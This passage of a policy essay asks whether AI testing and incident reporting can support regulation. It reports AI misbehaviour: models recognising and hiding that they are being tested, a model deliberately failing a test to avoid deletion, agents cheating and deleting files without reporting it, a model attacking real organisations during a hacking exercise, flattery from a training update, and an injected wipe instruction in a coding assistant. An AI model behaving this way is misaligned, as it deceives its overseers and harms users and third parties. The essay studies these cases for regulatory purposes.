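Grading was a bigger problem. Two other models judged every run, and people judged the same runs separately. The models' verdicts differed from the people's in 15 to 41% of tasks, or 23 to 64 verdicts on a test of 156 tasks. The model judges were usually more lenient, so their errors would tend to raise the total score, and a developer could improve its score by choosing a more lenient grader. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another, and some tasks had no obvious right answer. For example, it was unclear whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

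The other half of the exercise is more encouraging. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two open models 119 hacking tasks from two public collections, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools made a significant difference. Doubling the computing budget barely helped the model that kept running out of it. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. These were only two models, and a stronger one might make better use of a larger budget.

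The choice of exercises affected the results far more than any of these settings. One model solved over half of the easier collection with a budget of 125,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). On the harder collection, both models had solved barely 5% by 150,000 tokens. If a law required "a cybersecurity evaluation" without naming one, whoever picked the exercises would largely decide the result.

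A rule would also have to specify the number of attempts. In the easier collection, one model solved 49% of the exercises on some attempts but not on others, and the other did so for 57%. Suppose a model solves an exercise one time in five. It will usually fail a single-attempt test, but an attacker who tries ten times has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Persistence matters just as much in tests of safeguards. In 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a competition, hosted by AISI, in which nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. About 3.4% of the attacks worked, but every model failed at least once. If each attempt had that chance of success, about half of attackers would succeed within 20 tries.

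Nobody has yet shown that two laboratories following the same written procedure would get the same score. The joint exercise was not designed to test this, because Singapore ran the main fraud tests for everyone and the cybersecurity testers divided the settings among themselves.

Agents can also inflate their scores by cheating. CAISI, the American government's testing body, describes agents that solved tasks by finding information they were not meant to have. AISI treats its counts of cheating in cyber tests as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. A laboratory that checks its records carefully and discards these false successes will therefore report a lower capability score than one that doesn't.

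Testers sometimes have good reason to change a procedure quickly. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on, which was then AISI's standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). AISI no longer allows internet access as standard. If a law had fixed AISI's procedure that spring, every approved laboratory would have had to keep internet access on until lawmakers amended the law.

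### Models that recognise a test

Even a repeatable score can mislead if the model recognises the test, and such evaluation awareness has become much more common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate at 1 to 2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some later experimental models. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

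The highest figure comes from AISI, which announced its latest results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

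These percentages aren't directly comparable, because testers count different things. AISI's 96% includes every run in which Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic's figure for the same model is 43%, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic's figure includes only transcripts in which an investigator, using tools that read the model's internal states, linked the awareness to a choice the model made. If a rule capped evaluation awareness at 50%, Mythos 5.2 would fail by AISI's measure and pass by Anthropic's.

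A model's own statements are also a poor guide to whether it has recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for a pass mark only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness, and less when they added it. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic has published little or nothing on the size or even the direction of the effect.

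The possible error is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 30% of the time, testers will measure a rate of about 7%. If it suspects one 96% of the time, they will measure about 0.5%. With a pass mark of 1%, the model could go from failing to passing just by getting better at recognising tests, while remaining just as dangerous in use. The real distortion may be smaller, because a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it. But a regulator who doesn't know the size of the distortion can't adjust the pass mark to correct for it.

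The July incident shows that experts can agree on a result and still disagree about what it means. Anthropic and AISI each investigated, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, which could reflect improved training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A certificate based on those better scores would be much stronger evidence of safety if they came from training than if they came from test awareness.

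Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were not real. A developer might use this to excuse a failed test. The investigators advise against accepting that excuse, partly because Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it told them, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Their advice suggests a rule that counts a bad result against a model whatever it believed, but gives little weight to a good result from a model that recognised the test.

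Tests of dangerous capability have a related weakness, because a model may deliberately do badly on them. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that capable models may hold back in this way, and it has been improving the automated monitors it uses to catch models that do.

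Evaluators have two main ways to deal with models that suspect they are being tested. One is to make the test more realistic. AISI did this by building a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, where models considered that they might be in a test much less often than in the standard tool AISI had started from. The other is to examine the model's internal states, and even alter them to suppress its awareness of being tested. Apollo Research (2026) says outsiders can do this only if developers give them deeper access.

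Both remedies take specialised work that testers have to repeat as models improve. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but it is becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested could manage only six-minute problems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

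### How quickly a test wears out

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about a hundredfold in the two years it might take to write a rule.

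A regulator would have to revise a fixed limit less often if it could let the limit fall further behind the best models. The table below also uses two slower estimates, which METR (2026) published in January.

| METR's estimate of the doubling time | Growth in two years | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | about 100-fold | 7 months | 12 months |
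| 131 days (progress since 2023) | about 48-fold | 9 months | 14 months |
| 197 days (whole period) | about 13-fold | 13 months | 21 months |

On the latest estimate, a regulator would have to revise its limit about every seven months to keep it within a factor of four of the best models. If writing the rule took two years, three revisions would be due before the first version was finished. Even if the regulator accepted a tenfold gap and progress slowed to the lowest rate in the table, the limit would be out of date before it took effect.

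This applies to limits that officials base on what current models can do. A limit based on a harm doesn't need to change. For example, a rule against releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now, however capable other models become. But the test officials use to decide whether a model exceeds the limit does go out of date.

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, shows how fast that can happen. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the score would pass 90% by October 2027. A rule that was begun when the index launched and took two years to make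 would take effect that same month, when the best models' scores would hardly differ. Two scores are a weak basis for a forecast, but progress would have to slow considerably for the index to remain useful.

Cyber tests have lost their usefulness even faster. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new cyber range, a simulated company network for models to attack. The range had no deliberately planted way in, and its design had gone through a security review like a real company's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' ability rather than what a customer could do with them. By the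 time AISI published results from this range, its hardest, the range could no longer show which of the two newest models was the better attacker.

Evaluators respond by writing harder tests. In January, METR's set had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do, and its November update added much longer and more open-ended ones. Human experts still have to design these tests, because when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Open-ended tasks stay useful for longer but are harder to grade consistently, so evaluators who use them often have to give up some repeatability.

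### A common test that separates models

The best evidence that AI tests can already be used in regulation comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

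OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Some of these figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The gap between Google's two models suggests that a bad score reflects the particular model and that a developer can improve it.

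Differences this large are hard to explain by chance. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, so it must have cheated at least some of the time in 16 or more scenarios. But the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could come from a single scenario. A regulator could defend a rule that a score of 50% is unacceptable, but whether a model meets a 3% pass mark might depend on which scenarios the company happened to write.

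Gray Swan's results also don't meet some of the requirements for a legal test. One company ran every test, so nobody knows whether another laboratory would get the same scores. Gray Swan sensibly keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this stops outsiders from repeating the work. A regulator could solve this by giving several approved laboratories the same secret questions, much as examination boards do.

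The models with low cheating rates may also have cheated less because they recognised that they were being tested. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). High cheating rates don't have this problem, because a model that cheats in most runs of a test is unlikely to be hiding better behaviour. No one has shown how much damage a given cheating rate would cause in use, either. An agent that deletes other people's files in 1% of tasks may be tolerable on a student's laptop but not in a hospital's records system.

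### What a rule could require now

Security controls are the easiest to standardise, and requirements for them could go into a rule now. An inspector can check, for example, whether a company really requires two approvals before anyone copies a model's weights. Two competent inspectors should reach the same answer, the controls work the same way whether or not someone is checking, and each one guards against a specific harm, theft of the model.

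It is harder to certify that the controls would stop a skilled attacker. AISI's new range had no planted weaknesses, yet GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through defences that had completely stopped an earlier model. A rule should therefore require companies to repeat the attack test with the strongest available models, and should no longer accept an old pass.

A dangerous-knowledge test measures whether a model can give useful help with, for example, a biological weapon. A regulator can standardise the questions, grading and number of attempts, both for these tests and for tests of the safeguards meant to block such help. Gray Swan already reports the chance that a single attack gets past the safeguards, which for chemical weapons is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, half of all attackers would get past Astra's safeguards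 within about 50 attempts and Neon's within about 12, so a rule has to specify how many attempts a safeguard must withstand.

The main weakness of knowledge tests is that scores may not reflect how much harm a model could enable. A model that answers every question correctly may still not enable a novice to do the laboratory work, and one that answers badly may be underperforming deliberately. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses fixed question sets as only one part of its assessment of chemical and biological risk, alongside threat modelling, outside testing and a section on deliberate underperformance. A standard test is most useful here as a warning. A high score could oblige the company to add safeguards and commission a fuller expert study, but a low score shouldn't exempt it from that study.

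A regulator could require every developer to run a common test for agent misconduct and publish the result, and could block the worst performers from sensitive uses. It couldn't yet certify a model with a low misconduct score as safe. It would also need a quick way to change the test procedure, as AISI's experience with internet access shows. Lawmakers could name a technical body to choose the scenarios instead of writing them into the law, and could give each result an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues, whose graded audits combine a standard process with the auditor's own choice of methods, warn that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

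Assessments of loss-of-control risk depend most on expert judgement. Google's report assesses the risk against defined capability levels but adds a "holistic assessment" that sets out key assumptions, which is closer to a safety case than to a test with a pass mark. People may disagree about whether even a numerical threshold has been met. Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, where AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's investigation of the company as showing that it had already met it.

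METR had unusually deep access for that investigation, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. A rule could give evaluators a right to that access, require them to explain their reasoning, and let a regulator see the unredacted report, but it couldn't yet specify a test that would replace their judgement.

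## Whether AI failures will repeat or happen only once

Tests can't reveal every failure, so developers and regulators also have to learn from failures in use. That is much easier when failures repeat. In a 2001 paper on almost totally safe transport systems, Amalberti argued that failures largely stop repeating in the safest industries. An industry first removes the causes that produce many accidents. The accidents that remain come from unusual combinations of circumstances, so they have little in common, and explaining one does little to prevent the next. Amalberti also thinks the safety system itself helps cause many of these remaining accidents. Amalberti and colleagues give the example of aircraft software that was designed to protect against pilots' errors but contributed to several accidents and near misses because crews misunderstood its logic.

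### Fifty years of Norwegian trains

Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, examined Amalberti's argument using Norwegian railways. Between 1962 and 2011, collisions, derailments and trains hitting objects caused 23 fatal accidents and 81 deaths. Two accidents, in 1975 and 2000, accounted for 46 of the deaths. By 2011 the expected number of fatal train accidents was about 0.17 a year, or one every six years. At that rate, luck largely determines whether a given decade includes a disaster, and no one can tell from the accident record whether safety is still improving.

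The Norwegian record therefore supports Amalberti's claim that the last accidents are rare, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they are unlike one another. Both of the worst accidents were collisions in which a train may have passed a red signal, though investigators couldn't confirm this for the one in 2000. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, five months apart, also had the same cause. How similar accidents look depends partly on how much detail is used to describe them. In the 1975 collision, glare from the sun may have hidden which lamp was lit, and that exact situation may never recur. But Norwegian trains passed stop signals almost 700 times a year between 2006 and 2011, mostly without danger.

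When accidents become too rare to count, safety managers count lesser incidents instead. Norwegian railway staff reported 2,722 incidents in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011. The railways may have become more dangerous, or staff may have noticed more hazards or become more willing to report them. Elvik and Voll could not determine which explanation was correct, although serious accidents stayed rare.

They also found that people come to rely on safeguards that always work. One train driver admitted sometimes letting the automatic brakes stop the train. A freight yard near Oslo had gone nearly forty years without a serious accident when, in 2010, an operator released a brake by mistake and a set of empty container wagons rolled down to the harbour. A parking brake would have held them, but nobody at the yard knew that the rules required one.

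### How many trials a proof needs

A run of trials without a failure puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If a failure has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n times p is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1%.

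Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10 million takes 30 million trials without a failure. Aviation's target for the worst equipment failures is one in a billion per flight hour. Showing that a aircraft design meets it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. The world's airlines together make 38.7 million flights a year, averaging two and a half hours each, so they would need 31 years.

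In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. Comparing the answers of several separately written programs does not solve the problem, because proving that the programs fail independently would take just as much testing.

Aircraft makers rely on calculation instead. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) explains where their target came from. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them involved aircraft systems. Officials wanted to reduce that to fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and divided the target among them,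 so each failure had to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

For each function of the aircraft, engineers ask what could go wrong and how bad the result would be. A minor failure is allowed to happen once in a thousand hours. They usually design the aircraft so that a catastrophic failure requires several parts to fail together. Suppose each of two parts fails once in 100,000 hours. A manufacturer can demonstrate that rate by running 100 copies of each part continuously for about four months without a failure. If the two parts fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

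The argument depends on failures being independent and on the engineers' list of what can go wrong being complete. On the 737 MAX, one failed sensor was enough to set off MCAS. Vincent adds that nobody systematically checks the assumptions behind these calculations over an aircraft's working life. In AI, engineers could make such calculations for the equipment around a model, such as two separate controls on what an agent may delete, but not for the model itself, because it has no parts with known failure rates.

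### A billion requests a day

An AI failure that is rare per request can still repeat often, because models handle so many requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that people may query models billions of times a day. If one service handled a billion requests a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million requests would appear about 100 times a day. Within a month, its developer could collect about 3,000 examples, compare them and check whether a correction worked. If airliners crashed once in 10 million flights, investigators would have about four crashes a year to study.

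The developer must first find the 100 cases, though. If an automatic monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, it will produce 100,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. Some failures are obvious, such as an answer that repeats one word for pages, but a plausible wrong medical answer may never be noticed. For the worst failures, having 100 cases a day to learn from is not reassuring, because a single usable set of instructions for a biological weapon could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

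There are also far too few large training runs to learn from in this way. Five runs without a disaster are compatible with a risk of up to 45% per run, according to the exact formula (the 3/n shortcut is too crude for such small numbers). AI developers therefore have more evidence about everyday requests than airlines have about flights, but almost none about the rarest and most dangerous activities.

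### Copies fail together

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, but requests to copies of one model are not independent. Suppose 1,000 agents face the same new situation, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of handling it disastrously. If they fail independently, one will fail on average, and it is practically impossible for all of them to fail. If they are instead copies of a model that either always or never fails in that situation, the average is still one failure, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 fail at once. Real models fall somewhere between these cases because their answers vary between attempts.

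Shared flaws also make clean records less informative. If 30 million requests covered only 10,000 kinds of situation, and the model always failed or always succeeded in each kind, the developer would effectively have 10,000 trials. The upper bound on the share of situations in which the model fails would be 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. The sample would not include situations that had never come up, such as a new kind of attack.

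For the same reason, a model is a poor check on a copy of itself. Two reviewers who each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their errors were independent, but still one in 1,000 if the second were a copy that missed the same actions. The great advantage of copies is that a developer can correct all those on its own servers at once, while an airline has to retrain its pilots a few at a time.

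### Forecasting what has not happened yet

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate rare failures before anyone sees them. A request that a model usually refuses may still succeed occasionally. The researchers estimated the probability of success for each request in a small sample, plotted the ten highest values on a scale where they should form a straight line, and extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

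That is accurate enough to warn of failures but too rough to certify a system, because the true rate could be one in 100,000 when the forecast is one in a million. A day's use of a billion requests is about 11,000 times more than 90,000, so a forecast for it would have to extrapolate much further than the ones the researchers checked. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the old ones fail.

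Later methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe model, then correcting for how much less likely the real model is to give them. With 500 samples, this can estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000, which would otherwise take 10 to 20 times as many samples. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if a tenth of answers are long, a tenth of those are very long and a tenth of those are extremely long, then one answer in 1,000 is extremely long.

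Eshra and colleagues measured overlong and repetitive answers, which are far less serious than catastrophes, and their estimates varied substantially with the artificial prompts they used. They warn against reading the results as frequencies in real use. Researchers are also still working out how to judge such forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that a scoring method should be able to penalise underestimates and overestimates differently. This matters for safety because a developer who trusts an estimate that is too low may release a dangerous model.

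OpenAI has tested whether it can forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI measured after release.

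The results also give some evidence on whether failures carry over from one model to the next. For 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rate changed by less than half between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Assuming that every rate would stay the same predicted the GPT-5.4 rates about as well, on average, as the simulation did. For the 11 rates that changed more, the simulation was usually better.

GPT-5.1 had a new failure that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit without doing what its trainers intended. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

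They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of requests. At a billion requests a day, that would be about 30,000 occurrences a day. So the method can warn a developer about fairly common failures, but it can't rule out the rare ones that matter most for catastrophe.

### What the incident databases show

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, was inspired by incident reporting in aviation, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). It held 874 incidents when it was downloaded on 13 January 2025 for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). A separate collection, the AIAAIC Repository, had 1,009 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).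 The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories about incidents and also covers hazards that have not yet caused harm.

AI failures recur often enough that the AI Incident Database has a category, called a variant, for events whose causes, harms and systems resemble those of an earlier incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) presents a tool that helps editors match new reports to old incidents. Researchers have also sorted incidents into recurring types. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) mentions two such studies, one of 321 privacy incidents and one of 283 system failures. This is evidence against treating every AI failure as unique, although researchers who set out to build categories will naturally find similarities.

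The databases can't show how often failures recur. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on news articles. Journalists prefer new and dramatic events, so the hundredth case of a familiar failure may go unreported, and failures inside companies rarely reach the press. The databases also don't record how often people used the systems, which is needed to turn 874 incidents into a rate. A growing count has the same three possible explanations as the Norwegian one.

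Most databases also record the harm and the industry more consistently than how the failure happened. If one agent deletes files because it misread an instruction, and another because it followed an instruction planted by an attacker, both entries may describe data loss, but the remedies are different. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) tries to fix this by requiring entries to include how the agent failed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

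AI failures can recur in different forms. Within two years, citation errors from three companies' models reached the courts, despite wide publicity. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that OpenAI's ChatGPT had invented. Later that year, Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen admitted passing on false citations from Google's Bard. In May 2025, lawyers defending Anthropic in a copyright case apologised because Claude had given a real article the wrong title and authors. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter, warns that many reports only remind operators of hazards they already understand but find hard to avoid.

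In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company started withdrawing it three days later. It blamed a combination of training changes, including one that rewarded the model for users' approval, and acknowledged that some testers had felt something was slightly off. Many models flatter people to some degree, but this extreme flattery came from a single update. Other developers could learn from how the training had gone wrong and how OpenAI had overridden its testers' doubts.

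The third case, from July 2025, is a near miss. An attacker inserted an instruction into Amazon's Q coding assistant to wipe users' computers and delete their cloud data. Amazon distributed the altered version to customers, but said a syntax error had stopped the instruction from running. The attacker then told the news site 404 Media about it. Amazon's safeguards played no part in preventing the damage, and an attacker who wrote the code correctly and kept quiet might have succeeded.

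### Waymo counts its miles

Better records make it possible to calculate how often robotaxis crash. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The analysis is the company's own, and Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, explains how hard it is to compare new cars on favourable roads with all human drivers. Still, Waymo has a crash rate that others can dispute, and no frontier AI company can offer such a rate for its agents.

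Even this mileage is weak evidence about deaths. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Koopman adds that every software update can make past miles a less reliable guide to future ones. If an update changed the driving so much that earlier miles no longer counted, the fleet would have to start counting again from zero.

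The failures in the record repeat. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Because the cars share their software, one car's mistake showed that the rest of the fleet might make it too, and the state acted before anyone died.

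Recalls work well for failures like these because engineers can identify a pattern and correct it. Koopman notes that regulators don't usually recall a car just because it crashes more often than others for no identifiable reason. A good average can also hide a pattern. In Koopman's thought experiment, self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing. Comparing deaths with exposure would show the improvement, but regulators would need a description of each crash to find the pattern.

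### What aviation does with a near miss

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

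American aviation then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Confidentiality seems to matter, since Amalberti and colleagues write that doctors in Florida reported fewer adverse events after the state gave the public access to hospitals' quality records.

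These NASA reports help people find hazards. But *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that, according to NASA, they can't be used to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common. Aviation therefore also relies on flight counts and on investigations by bodies separate from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator. These investigations are meant to prevent the next accident, and courts decide separately who was to blame.

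Proposals for AI copy parts of this arrangement. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend a system for reporting harm after release and suggest that existing regulators could handle many of the risks it uncovers. Anthropic's framework would also cover some near misses. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes how some industries began looking for precursors to accidents after having accidents of their own, while others copied those industries. AI developers can copy them too, before having a catastrophe of their own.

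*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that most jurisdictions had no legal mandate, common categories or standard procedure for reporting AI incidents. The European Union does require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that a draft of the EU's code of practice also asked these developers for a root-cause analysis. Under that draft, developers would investigate their own incidents, whereas aviation uses crash investigators who do not work for the airline.

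Outsiders would struggle to take over that work because they lack the records. OpenAI acknowledges that often only the companies that built frontier models have the most informative evidence about how those models behave. An independent investigator would need a right to see the relevant conversations and internal messages. The developer would also have to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and its tools. Incident reports should include how many requests or agent tasks the model had handled, so that readers can calculate an incident rate.

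The confidentiality of aviation's reporting systems is harder to copy. A report from one of many thousands of airline pilots can remain anonymous, but perhaps only thirty people at an AI company know that a training run went wrong, and their managers could easily guess who reported it. Legal protection against dismissal would therefore matter more than removing names from reports.

Researchers can put an AI model involved in an accident back into a similar situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, whereas nobody can fly a crashed aircraft again. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues did something like this when they recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulations. Investigators can therefore learn much more from a single AI accident than from a single air crash, provided that the developer has kept the model and the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the reconstruction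 as a test.

### Which failures people can learn from

Frontier AI is far from the state that Amalberti described, in which an industry has removed the common causes of accidents and only freak accidents remain. Developers have not removed common causes such as invented citations and agents that cheat or delete files. AI accidents could still seem unique if companies replace models before their failures have time to repeat. The lack of a pattern would then reflect immaturity and would not be evidence of safety.

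Learning from incidents works well for failures that recur within a model or across companies. Developers can share descriptions of these failures, add them to tests and check whether they become less frequent. A reporting system like aviation's could help most with failures of this kind, and the main obstacle is that companies keep their records to themselves.

For failures new to one generation of models, speed matters more. If an investigation takes a year and the developer replaces its model every six months, the report will describe a model that few people still use. A developer can learn sooner by releasing a new model gradually. If it receives a billion requests a day, sending 1% of them to the new model for one day gives 10 million trials, in which a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 requests should appear about 100 times. The slower investigation is still worth doing because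 it reveals flaws in the developer's methods, and the next model may come from the same training process.

Learning from incidents can't be the main defence against failures that leave no chance of correction, such as an engineered epidemic, the theft of a dangerous model's weights or a lasting loss of control over an AI system. A clean record gives little reassurance about these failures, because the record would also be clean shortly before the first disaster. Safeguards have to be in place beforehand, and the only incidents that can help improve them are near misses. For example, if an intruder gets past two of the three controls protecting a model's weights, the company should investigate as if the theft had succeeded, rather than count the event as proof that its controls work.

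## Whether AI rules already in force have frozen practice or gone out of date

A rule freezes practice when companies keep an inferior method because the rule names it. Proving this requires identifying a better method, a company that wanted to use it and a requirement that prevented the company from doing so. A rule goes out of date when companies obey it but it fails to stop the danger. The American reactor criteria of 1971, written around one design and one kind of accident, both froze practice and went out of date to some degree.

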